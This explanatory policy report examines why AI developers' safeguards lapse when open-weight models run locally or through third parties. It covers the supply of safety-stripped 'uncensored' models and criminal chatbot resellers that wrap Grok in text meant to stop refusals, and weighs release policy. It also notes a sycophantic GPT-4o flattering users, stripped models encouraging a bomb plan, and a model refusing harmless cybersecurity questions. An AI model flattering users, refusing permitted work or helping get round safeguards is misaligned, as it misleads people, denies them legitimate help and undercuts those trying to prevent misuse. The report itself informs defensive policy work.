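# Unrestricted AI tools run locally or by third parties: why developers' safeguards do not reach them, and the policy options

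## Where AI safeguards sit and why they do not follow the model

An unrestricted AI tool is an AI program, most often a chatbot or an image generator, that complies with harmful requests. Some of these tools never had safeguards. Others are existing models whose safeguards someone removed, or models run for customers by a company that chooses not to apply safeguards. Mainstream developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, monitor how customers use their services and train their models to decline certain requests.

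Most of that protection is built into the service people use to reach a model, and only a small part into the model itself. Someone who runs a copy on a home computer, or uses a third party with laxer rules, bypasses that service and loses most of the protection. How much remains depends on who holds the model and who runs it.

### Weights, and who holds them

An AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's software adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model produces good text or images. Everything the model learns in training is stored in the file, including any tendency to refuse requests. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. They can also change its behavior by training it further on material they choose, a process called fine-tuning.

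The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5.6, keeps the weights and runs the model on servers under its control. People use the model through a website or an app, or send requests from their own software through an API (application programming interface). An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, usually from a model repository, a website such as Hugging Face where people publish models. People often loosely call these models "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. The report describes a range of release options, from models that no outsider can access to models published complete. For safeguards, the point on that range where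 the weights leave the developer's control matters far more than any other.

Running a model locally means running it on hardware the user controls, with no outside service involved. How hard this is depends mostly on the model's size. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller of the two open-weight models it released in August 2025 runs on systems with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. The larger one fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor of the kind found in data centres. The most capable open-weight models are much larger. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues expect misuse of models that large to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial hardware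 and skill.

That reasoning applies less well to people who are content to rent a machine than to those who want to own one. Inference providers are companies that run models on their own servers for customers, and they can run an open-weight model without the developer's help. OpenAI does not serve its gpt-oss models through ChatGPT or its API, so everyone who uses them either runs them or relies on someone else who does.

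People have ordinary reasons to use open-weight models. A hospital or law firm can keep sensitive records on its own premises, and a user without a reliable internet connection can work offline. Someone who runs a model locally pays only for computing. Even through a hosted service, the savings can be large. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the cost of one long simulated hacking exercise at about $85 on Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6, $46 on Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. Researchers who study the internal workings of models often need the weights, and the institute's own staff do some of this research. Local users can also adapt a model to a language or trade that large developers neglect, and no provider can alter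 or retire the model they have built on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that these benefits may outweigh the added risk of open release, but only for models not capable enough to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues cite the same judgement but leave out this important condition.

### What each safeguard depends on

Developer-level safeguards are protections that a model's developer builds into it or applies on the servers that run it. Service safeguards are filters, monitoring, identity checks and account bans that anyone running the model can apply, whether or not they developed it. On a closed service, the same company develops and runs the model, so the two kinds of safeguard are easy to confuse.

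A developer can first act when choosing the training data, by removing hazardous material so that the model never learns it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, with particular attention to biosecurity. This safeguard requires control of only the training data, so it goes wherever the weights go. However, filters make mistakes on datasets as large as those used for training, and a model can use dangerous information it never learned if somebody supplies it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a text containing the answers.

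Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The learned refusals are stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, so they also travel with every copy, but anyone who has a copy can alter those weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make this laborious. Researchers are still trying to improve models' ability to withstand such changes, which they call tamper resistance. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data accidentally weakened a model's refusals.

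Some refusal training also depends on a service around the model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Someone has to identify and flag those users, and nobody would do so if the model ran on a private computer.

Filters are separate programs that check a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes another kind, which tracks the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. All of these require control of the machine that runs the model. A developer can publish a filter for others to use, as OpenAI did with the downloadable model gpt-oss-safeguard, but the person running the software decides whether to switch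 it on. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025), the UK AI Security Institute judged that users can trivially disable such add-ons, but that they are still worth releasing because they guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and give companies a starting point for building products.

Monitoring covers use over time. OpenAI runs automated systems that look across many conversations for unsafe patterns that no single message would reveal. This works only if requests pass through the operator's computers and the operator keeps some record of them. Identity checks, which the industry calls "know your customer" after the banking rule, also require the operator to control access to the model. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive biological and cybersecurity abilities of GPT-5.6 for trusted defenders, and it planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity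 work to a group of testers first. Such restrictions are effective only while people cannot get the same model another way.

Account bans work only where people need an account to use the model. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, and overturned about 42,000 of those bans after some 398,000 appeals. The total shows how much enforcement a closed service can carry out, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the bans prevented, because the company can ban people for any breach of its terms, including use from a country it does not serve. Over the same six months Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child exploitation cases, most of them after an uploaded file matched known abuse material. A developer cannot make such reports when the model runs on the user's own machine, because it never receives the files.

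Finally, a developer can fix or withdraw a closed model. Anthropic halted access to its most advanced models in June 2026, after the US government declared them a security risk and barred anyone outside the country from using them, as Good Morning America reported in *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026). Anthropic could cut off access because every request went through servers it controlled.

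### Which safeguards lapse

The table compares these requirements across three situations: a downloaded model, a third-party service that runs another company's open-weight model, and a tool that never had safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it needs | Downloaded model | Third-party service | Tool without safeguards from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of training data | Developer controls the training material | Remains | Remains | Absent |
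| Refusal training | Developer controls training, and nobody alters the weights later | Remains until someone alters the weights | Remains unless the operator uses altered weights | Absent |
| Input and output filters | Control of the machine running the model | Lapse unless the user adds them | Operator's choice | Absent |
| Monitoring, identity checks, bans | Requests pass through an operator who keeps accounts or records | Lapse | Operator's choice | Absent unless a host adds them |
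| Updates and withdrawal | Control of every working copy | Lapse; the user may ignore a new version | Operator's choice | Depends on whoever distributes it |

A downloaded model has none of the safeguards that depend on a server, and the user needs no special skill to avoid them. Only the safeguards that the developer built into the weights remain. If the user, or someone who handled the model earlier, has also trained away its refusals, the result is a safety-stripped model, which people often share or sell as "uncensored". The selection of training data still limits what such a model knows, but few other safeguards remain.

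When a third party offers a model as a service, it controls the machine and can apply every service safeguard that a large developer applies. Many operators have commercial or legal reasons to apply some of these safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model has no technical means of forcing them to. OpenAI notes in the gpt-oss model card that companies deploying the models will sometimes need to add protections to match those on its own products.

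Some third-party services run no model themselves and pass their customers' requests to a closed model through its API, though from outside they can look identical to services that run their own. The developer's filters and monitoring still apply to these requests. However, the developer has a record of the service's account, not of the person using the service, so its identity checks do not cover that person and its sanction is to cut off the whole service. Some developers also let customers alter a closed model's weights by fine-tuning it through an API, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can override refusals this way too. The developer still hosts the altered copy and can examine it or shut it down.

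Tools that never had safeguards are easy to overlook because nobody has to remove anything. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British think tank's commentary on the international report of that name, reports that 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards. This figure counts tools, not dangerous uses, and most of the tools serve legitimate research. Purpose-built abuse tools are made or adapted for one harmful purpose, such as producing sexual images of real people without their consent, so a refusal would defeat the point of the product.

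### One request by four routes

Suppose that someone wants help breaking into a company's computer network, and sends the same request by four different routes.

The first route takes the message to a closed chatbot, whose operator already holds an account for this person and perhaps a verified identity. A filter can stop the message before the model receives it. If the message passes, the model may refuse. If the model begins to answer, another classifier may cut the answer off partway or block it before it reaches the screen. If all of that fails, the company still has a record of the conversation, and an automated review may connect it with others from the same account. The company can then close the account and fix the weakness so that the same approach fails for everyone else. None of these barriers is reliable alone, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that users still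 sometimes get harmful output from well-defended systems. But a person has to get past several barriers in a row, and the operator can learn from each attempt.

Now the person downloads an ordinary open-weight model and asks it the same thing on a computer at home. The only barrier is the model's own training, which may well lead it to refuse. But nobody else sees the request or counts the attempts, so a fiftieth try carries no more risk than the first. Even a model whose safety training has not been removed may not refuse much. When the UK AI Security Institute set hacking tasks for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, safeguards were little obstacle. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers soon got around the refusals. These were test exercises in a field where attack and defence involve much the same work, so they are weaker evidence of how the models would treat a plainly criminal request.

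Running a safety-stripped copy on the same computer removes the last barrier, so the model answers as well as it can. No company receives the request, and no company could stop the answer if it did. The remaining limits on harm are the model's capability, the person's skill and equipment, the target's network defenses, and the chance that the police discover the plan some other way. How much the answer matters depends on its uplift, which is what the tool lets a person do beyond what they could do by other available means. The person doesn't need to know how to strip a model because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one skilled team can do it and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

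Lastly, the person sends the request to a website that runs an open-weight model and advertises that it refuses nothing. This is less private than using a home computer, which the website's customers may not realize. The operator can read the request, log it, link it to a payment, refuse it, or give the record to investigators, though it has built its business on not interfering. The model's developer cannot see the request, just as in the home computer cases. If the website instead relayed requests to a closed model, that model's developer would receive the request under the website's name and could block it.

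The operator of a closed chatbot can observe requests and wants to prevent harm. The operator of an unrestricted website can also observe requests but prefers not to. On a home computer, the user is the only operator. A legal duty can therefore change how a website's operator behaves, but when a wrongdoer runs the model at home, there is no separate operator to place the duty on.

### Why release cannot be reversed

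Casper and colleagues illustrate the last of the safeguards, withdrawal, with two releases that OpenAI made within four months of each other in 2025.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could tell that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem within hours. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to do anything, and they could not have kept the faulty version in ChatGPT.

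In August OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss. When Casper and colleagues wrote about it, people were downloading the larger model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, a figure that may include repeat downloads by the same people. If a comparable fault had come to light, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked everybody to switch, but it could not have changed existing copies. The company acknowledged on the day of release that if determined attackers altered the models to get around refusals, it would have no way to add protections or revoke access.

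The comparison is limited because the GPT-4o fault concerned the model's personality and had little to do with criminal misuse, and because OpenAI has so far had no reason to want to recall gpt-oss. Before releasing gpt-oss, the company ran its own test by fine-tuning the larger model for harm. It concluded that even the altered version stayed below its "High" danger threshold in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Testing before release is sensible when a model cannot be recalled, but it leaves the safety case heavily dependent on a single test that used that year's attack methods.

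A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't undo the release, as Tse and colleagues observe. Copies cross borders as easily as any other file, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) presents the misuse of open-weight models as a problem that countries share. Removing a model from a repository deters casual users, and the UK AI Security Institute thinks it slows the spread, particularly if the developer also offers a safer and better replacement. That replacement appeals to people who want a better model, but someone who has kept the old one for uses that a safer model would block has no reason to delete it.

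## How unrestricted tools are made, copied and sold

Few people who run a safety-stripped model removed its safeguards themselves. Typically, one person alters the model and publishes it, and someone else compresses it to fit an ordinary computer. Others may then build applications around the compressed copy. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the fullest account of this supply chain. It draws on public pages from the largest model repository and from a site where programmers share code.

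### Makers and copiers

The researchers searched the repository for 55 terms that suggest a model's safeguards have been removed, some of them in Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything 15 prolific accounts had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 results and discarded 30% as irrelevant. The rest, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026, included 3,471 original safety-stripped models and 8,164 repackaged copies. Repackaging mostly means compression, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory, but makes it somewhat less accurate. These totals are approximate because no human checked GPT-5's sorting and 10a Labs did not measure how often it was wrong.

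At least 1,055 accounts published original safety-stripped models, and at least 1,011 published copies. Most of the accounts that made originals (61%) published only one model, and only 24% of these accounts also made copies. Copying is far more concentrated, with three accounts producing 52% of all copies and one of them producing 36% on its own. That account takes requests from the public and has partly automated the work. Another belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds and seems to handle safety-stripped ones only because they are among the models in circulation. Much of the copying therefore requires no interest in harmful uses.

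If a model's maker leaves or the repository removes the original, copies stay available under other names and in other formats. Each original has an average of 2.4 copies, but the number varies widely, and other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals. One of the three big copying accounts, which had made 936 copies, has disappeared from the repository since 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs states that the account's work survives in further copies but doesn't say how many. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of spread in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They searched five other hosting sites for models from the main repository and found 3,826, a third of all those they had identified.

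In the 22 months before November 2025, makers published about 89 originals a month. A programmer then released free software that automates the removal of refusals, which had previously taken specialist knowledge. Over the next four and a half months, makers published about 338 originals a month, and the number of makers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

The new software accounts for only part of the increase. It produced 54% of new originals in early 2026. The remainder, around 155 a month that people made by other means or did not label, is still well above the old average. Numbers were also already rising. Lin and colleagues, who count copies as well as originals, found 42 new models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025.

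Makers work with whatever good models developers have released. Chinese models accounted for 1% of new uploads in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed near half. 10a Labs attributes this to the popularity of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and sees little sign that makers prefer models because they are Chinese.

### Applications

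An application puts a model behind a chat window or connects it to other software, so that people can use it without handling the weights. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site that use a safety-stripped model, recommend one, or select one by default. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, before the release of software that automated the removal of safeguards. The company links this growth to easier ways of installing models, and notes that one model family that is unusually easy to install powers 30% of the applications. The timing is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. It suggests that thousands of extra models on a repository may add little to use if few people can easily run them.

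10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the absence of safeguards. It classed the rest as "ambiguous" and none as benign, although 16% of the applications process documents. As before, an AI classifier made these judgements without a human check.

Lin and colleagues reached a very different result in 2025. Two security specialists spent a week reading search results by hand and identified 229 applications on the same site. They judged most of them benign and only 14, or 6%, malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling rather than hacking. Part of the gap must come from the search terms, since 10a Labs searched for types of application as well as for model names, and part from the later date. The two teams also classified applications by different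 criteria. The 25% figure is best read as a rough estimate of what the applications' developers say they are for, not of how much harm they do. Most of the applications have a small following. All 1,643 together have about 11,600 "stars", the site's equivalent of a bookmark, or about seven each.

### Why the counts differ

Other researchers have counted the models in different ways and arrived at quite different numbers. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the same repository for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 model pages. *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026), by the security company ThreatDown, used a shorter list of words and merged duplicates. Lin and colleagues trained a program to infer whether a model was likely to have working safeguards, based on its training data and the earlier models it was derived from.

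| Study | Data up to | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without working safeguards for any reason, including copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Model pages that matched a list of keywords, including copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals and copies published since January 2024, counted separately | 3,471 and 8,164 |
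| ThreatDown | July 2026 | Models whose names carry one of five labels, duplicates merged | 6,644, from 15,865 uploads |

Most of the disagreement is about what to count. Around 75% of the models that Lin and colleagues found are compressed copies, which 10a Labs reports separately and ThreatDown counts together with the original. Lin and colleagues also use the broadest definition, which includes models that never had safety training. The most downloaded model on their list, with about 20 million downloads, is an early release by the French developer Mistral that had no moderation to remove, so its downloads are almost no evidence of demand for harmful answers. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which will have matched some models that people made for writing fiction.

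10a Labs' originals and copies add up to 11,635, almost exactly the total that Lin and colleagues reached. This is a coincidence, as the two studies cover different periods and use different definitions. ThreatDown's 6,644 is the most recent and easiest to interpret count of distinct models whose publishers advertise them as unrestricted. It relies on the publishers' labels, and nobody tested whether those labels are accurate.

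Two of the studies did test a sample of models. Sokhansanj put unsafe requests to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones, on subjects including election disinformation, crime and evading regulation. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (Later writers, including 10a Labs, sometimes quote 74.1%, a figure from Sokhansanj's preprint that the published paper revised.) Size made little difference, and some models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful questions to 84 of the models their program had flagged. These models answered 69% of the time, compared with 23% for models with safeguards.

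A typical safety-stripped model therefore still refuses or fails to fulfil a fifth to a third of harmful requests, despite the advertising. The tests also defined compliance loosely. Sokhansanj counted vague, partial answers as compliance, and Lin and colleagues counted any reply that lacked a standard refusal phrase, although they scored harmfulness separately and found the flagged models' answers much more harmful on average. Neither test established whether the instructions in an answer would work.

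### Chatbots for criminals

Running a model at home takes a suitable computer and some patience, and many people would rather pay to use a website. Sellers on hacking forums and the ordinary web offer subscription chatbots that they say will answer anything, and they often claim to have built the model themselves. Security researchers seldom believe them. The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* covered an analysis of new chatbots sold as WormGPT, the best-known criminal brand. The analysis found that each was adapted from an existing model. The original WormGPT had closed in August 2023, according to the security company Rapid7. Another security company, ReliaQuest, found from forum discussions that most criminals prefer to adapt existing models because it is cheaper, faster and more reliable than building their own.

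Many of these services have no model of their own and resell access to a mainstream one. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* described a market that had settled by the end of 2025 around sellers who bypass the safeguards of commercial AI platforms. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, published in August 2026, examined one such chatbot. The site's code listed its suppliers and identified Grok, the closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the main model. The operator forwards each customer's request to Grok with added text meant to stop it from refusing, then sells the reply as the output of its own unrestricted AI. When the researchers asked, the chatbot also said it was Grok, but they gave this little weight because an operator can make a chatbot say anything.

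Paid subscriptions to that service cost $12.99 to $99 a month. It advertises more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. If those figures are roughly right and cover the same period, few of its customers use it much.

xAI could cut this service off by closing its account, but the other suppliers see less. ThreatDown notes that the company handling payments sees only a payment and the company carrying the traffic sees only traffic, so that someone who wanted to shut the whole operation down would have to complain to about a dozen firms, none of which has the full picture.

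Other sellers appear to run an open-weight model themselves, and no developer can cut them off. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes one that the security company Sophos spotted in August 2026. The seller advertised the service on the forum for $35 to $75 a month and listed cheaper plans under different names on its own website. The seller claimed to have its own model with 120 billion weights. Sophos could not confirm this and thought, with low confidence, that the service ran on Qwen. When the researchers used the cheapest plan to request a simple piece of malware, the service supplied the code with an explanation in Russian. They did not run the code, so they did not establish whether it works.

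Similar uncertainty affects the whole subject. The researchers mostly work for companies that sell protection against cybercrime, and the tools' sellers have good reason to exaggerate. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* described a video of one notorious chatbot as an advertising stunt and said that alarmed posts on security blogs had added to the chatbot's mystique.

The identity company Okta found more than half a dozen services advertising illegal access to AI models, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026). The operator of one service could read every prompt its customers sent.

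### Commercial services with lawful customers

Some companies sell unrestricted models openly. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* profiled a startup in Palo Alto that offers a version of Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. The startup appears to be targeting software developers who are tired of having their requests refused. After June 2026, many of Anthropic's customers had complained that its Fable 5 model refused harmless questions because they touched on cybersecurity or biology. The startup keeps a few limits and says its models will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it alarming that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

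The commercial and hobbyist trades overlap. 10a Labs describes an online marketplace that sells access to 144 models, including mainstream ones such as GPT-5.4 and others it advertises as uncensored. The company behind the marketplace paid a well-known hobbyist to make one of the latter. Volunteers then produced 73 repackaged versions of that model, using the same accounts that copy other models. About 77 projects on the code-sharing site use either the model or the marketplace's service, ranging from coding assistants to at least one imitation of WormGPT. A business with mostly lawful customers can therefore still supply a model or service that criminals use.

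Hosted services of this kind were rare until recently. In October 2025, Sokhansanj checked a large site that gives access to many companies' models and found that only one of its 529 models was uncensored. Smaller consumer websites were more common. Lin and colleagues confirmed 52 that ran on models without safeguards, including 37 that offered erotic role-play and 10 that offered help with hacking or malicious code. One of the role-play sites had more than 14,000 active users and charged from $19.99 a month.

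Lin and colleagues classify all erotic role-play services as malicious. That is hard to accept without exceptions, because sexual fiction written for adults is legal in many countries. However, they also cite reports that the site with 14,000 users had offered scenarios about child sexual abuse. Their count of malicious services would be much smaller without the role-play and storytelling sites.

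### Who the users are

The purposes publishers advertise give some idea of demand. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of their 11,598 models and found that 44% advertised uncensored content in general, 30% advertised erotic role-play, and under 4% mentioned offensive cybersecurity. They also searched 16,106 listings on three criminal forums and found only 32 that named one of these models. This is certainly an undercount, since sellers often hide which model they use, but safety-stripped models had not become a major topic on the forums by mid-2025.

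Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a radio report by the US network NPR, gives several lawful reasons for wanting an unrestricted model. Security researchers have to study attacks to stop them, and ordinary models may refuse to help. Police can use a modified model to simulate what a terrorist might plan. Others object to refusals on principle. The programmer who automated the removal of refusals told NPR that he finds it intellectually stifling for a handful of companies to decide what is acceptable. He also said that power will become permanently entrenched if only the powerful have unrestricted models. He compares a model to a search engine, which criminals also use.

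The evidence of harmful use is mostly anecdotal. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have asked an uncensored AI how much explosive it would take to destroy a skyscraper. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted help with scam calls was referred to the software that automates removing models' safeguards. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, was more troubled by the tone of some modified models, which responded to a plan to build a bomb with cheerful encouragement. He fears how that could affect someone who has nobody else to talk to.

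Better evidence is scarce because a model on a home computer sends no requests to anyone. The repository counts downloads but does not publish how many people made them, and someone who sets up the same model on a second machine may be counted twice. One download can also serve many people if a company runs the model for its customers or friends share the file. ThreatDown counted 22 million downloads of its 6,644 models in 30 days. The previous year, Sokhansanj had found 43 million downloads for the 8,608 pages in his study. That was not much more than the 38 million for one popular Qwen model with its safeguards in place. Demand is clearly substantial, but neither figure can be used to work out how many people use the models or how many use them to commit crimes.

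SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, covers privately run models, which could be studied because their owners had left them open to the internet. Researchers at two security companies scanned for 293 days and found 175,108 computers in 130 countries running models that outsiders could reach. At least 201 of these, or about one in 900, carried standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. This count could miss other unrestricted models, because the scan could read only some of the instructions, and a model whose safeguards have been removed doesn't need any. The scan also missed computers closed to outsiders, and people with something to hide would presumably close theirs. The researchers often could not tell who was responsible for the exposed computers, and they could not identify the type of network for nearly a fifth of them.

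## The case for limiting the release of capable models

Nobody can recall a model's weights after release, so some researchers, campaigners and AI developers want the most capable models tested for dangerous abilities while the weights are still on one company's servers. The results would determine whether the developer may publish the weights and, if not, who else may have them. Few of these advocates object to open-weight models as such.

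### The argument

A model good enough to help a biologist plan an experiment, or a programmer find a security flaw, can also help someone who means harm. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, which introduces a 2026 paper on US policy towards open-weight models and biological weapons, gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a sect that tried to make an anthrax weapon in 1993. The sect had money and motivation but little expertise, and it used the wrong strain of bacterium. The fear is that a capable model could supply the expertise. The paper concedes that models' high scores on virology questions have not yet translated cleanly into the ability to guide someone through a whole weapons project, so this premise is partly a forecast.

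Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove whatever safeguards come with them. A developer considering publication should therefore assume that some people will use the model without its safeguards.

The decision to publish a model is also the last one that covers every copy. Afterwards a government can still act against websites, sellers or individual users, but each measure reaches only some of the copies. Supporters of limits are therefore unwilling to wait for proof of harm. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) accept in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they don't count this as evidence of safety, because models are becoming more capable and a developer cannot undo a mistaken release.

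Withholding a model's weights also gives up the benefits of open release, so none of this shows that any particular model should stay closed. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates the trade-off for models capable enough to raise the risk of pandemics. It values a life at $1 million to $10 million and puts the expected damage from publishing the weights at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, which implies roughly 100,000 deaths a year on average. To offset that damage, open release would have to raise GDP by around 0.1% to 1% more than offering the same model as a closed service would, and the essay expresses doubt that it could.

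A closed service is the right comparison, because people could still use the model. But the calculation assumes that keeping the weights private would prevent most of the harm, and even well-defended services let some harmful answers through. It also leaves out any way that open models reduce other risks, although according to the essay they lower the risk that people lose control of AI. The figures are best read as showing how large the economic benefits would have to be to outweigh the harm at a given level of danger. They don't establish that any existing model is that dangerous.

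### Tiers of release

Özcan and her co-authors at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, want to replace the choice between open and closed release with a series of tiers, in which a developer may widen access only as far as it can demonstrate safety. Government AI safety institutes would set the risk thresholds and document the test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A developer could then present a safety case, a set of precise claims about a model's safety, each backed by evidence and argument.

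Under Özcan and colleagues' proposal, most models would probably remain free for anyone to download, and developers would not have to withdraw those already published. If a leading model exceeded the thresholds but offered clear scientific benefits, only credentialed researchers could download it. The precedents are dbGaP and UK Biobank, two repositories of biomedical data that check researchers before giving them access. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements. The proposal would leave those unpublished, even though most of the world might then have no access to them.

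*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the security organization NTI, sets out a similar scheme for specialized biological tools. It covers how to rank the tools by risk, what makes a user legitimate and how to verify a user's identity. It also points out that managed access gives somebody a basis for overseeing how people use the tools.

The weak point in the tiers is the verified download. A vetted researcher receives a file that is as easy to copy as any other, and a single leak makes a restricted release public. Sandboxes avoid this because the weights never leave a controlled machine, but they are less useful to a researcher who wants to run the model on private data or change it freely. Both cost money to run, and under the proposal, developers who believe in openness are expected to pay.

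Tiers also need a standard that all developers share, because one company's caution achieves little if another publishes an equivalent model. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A few weeks later, an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. As Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, those benchmarks do not match whatever Anthropic measured, so R1 may not have been as dangerous.

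### Testing a model without its safeguards

Testers can remove a model's safeguards before testing it, which answers the objection that testing the original is pointless if criminals will use a stripped copy. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls this objection common and gives a weaker answer, that closed models have the same weakness because customers can fine-tune some of them and rivals can copy their abilities by distillation, which means training one model on another's output. That answer is only partly convincing, because a developer can shut down a fine-tuned copy on its own servers, and distillation takes far more work than altering a file that someone has already downloaded.

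One proposal would have every developer of advanced open-weight models try to remove the safeguards from its own model before release and publish the results. If the safeguards were easy to remove and the model was highly capable, the developer would limit or cancel the release. Supporters have complained that no major open-weight release came with such a test.

OpenAI came close to meeting the proposal with gpt-oss, which it delayed in July 2025 for more safety testing, as Özcan and colleagues recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* It tested a copy fine-tuned for harm to measure how dangerous an altered model could become, but the proposal also calls for measuring how much work the alteration takes. The danger matters more, because only one skilled team has to do that work before others can use the result. The amount of work could still matter for the very largest models, which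 few teams can afford to alter.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged its own model by its own rules, with no outside oversight, and approved the release because gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available. Under that standard, each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last, and many small increases could add up to a large one without any developer failing the test. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluation.

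### Anthropic's position

Anthropic is the best-known company to argue for compulsory testing. It has released no open-weight models and competes with companies that do. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a much lower price. US officials considered restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter asking the government not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement explaining why.

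Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States. That risk doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, since a state might train the most dangerous model in secret. To address it, he recommends controls on the sale of advanced chips and action against large-scale distillation.

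His second worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he agrees with Özcan and colleagues that open weights can make this harder to prevent. But he thinks stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would be useless, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would instead require all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Alignment risks come from a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.

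He also disputes the industry letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample comes from biology, where he fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defense takes years even in the best case. He presents this as a concern that still needs to be tested.

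The body of the statement does not specify what should happen to a model that fails. The developer of a closed model could add filters or restrict the dangerous features to approved customers. An open-weight developer has few such remedies. It can remove material from the training data or withhold the weights. A rule that treats open and closed models identically would therefore stop more open releases than closed ones. MacCarthy argues more directly that a review has no force unless the government bans models that fail it.

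### A two-week delay

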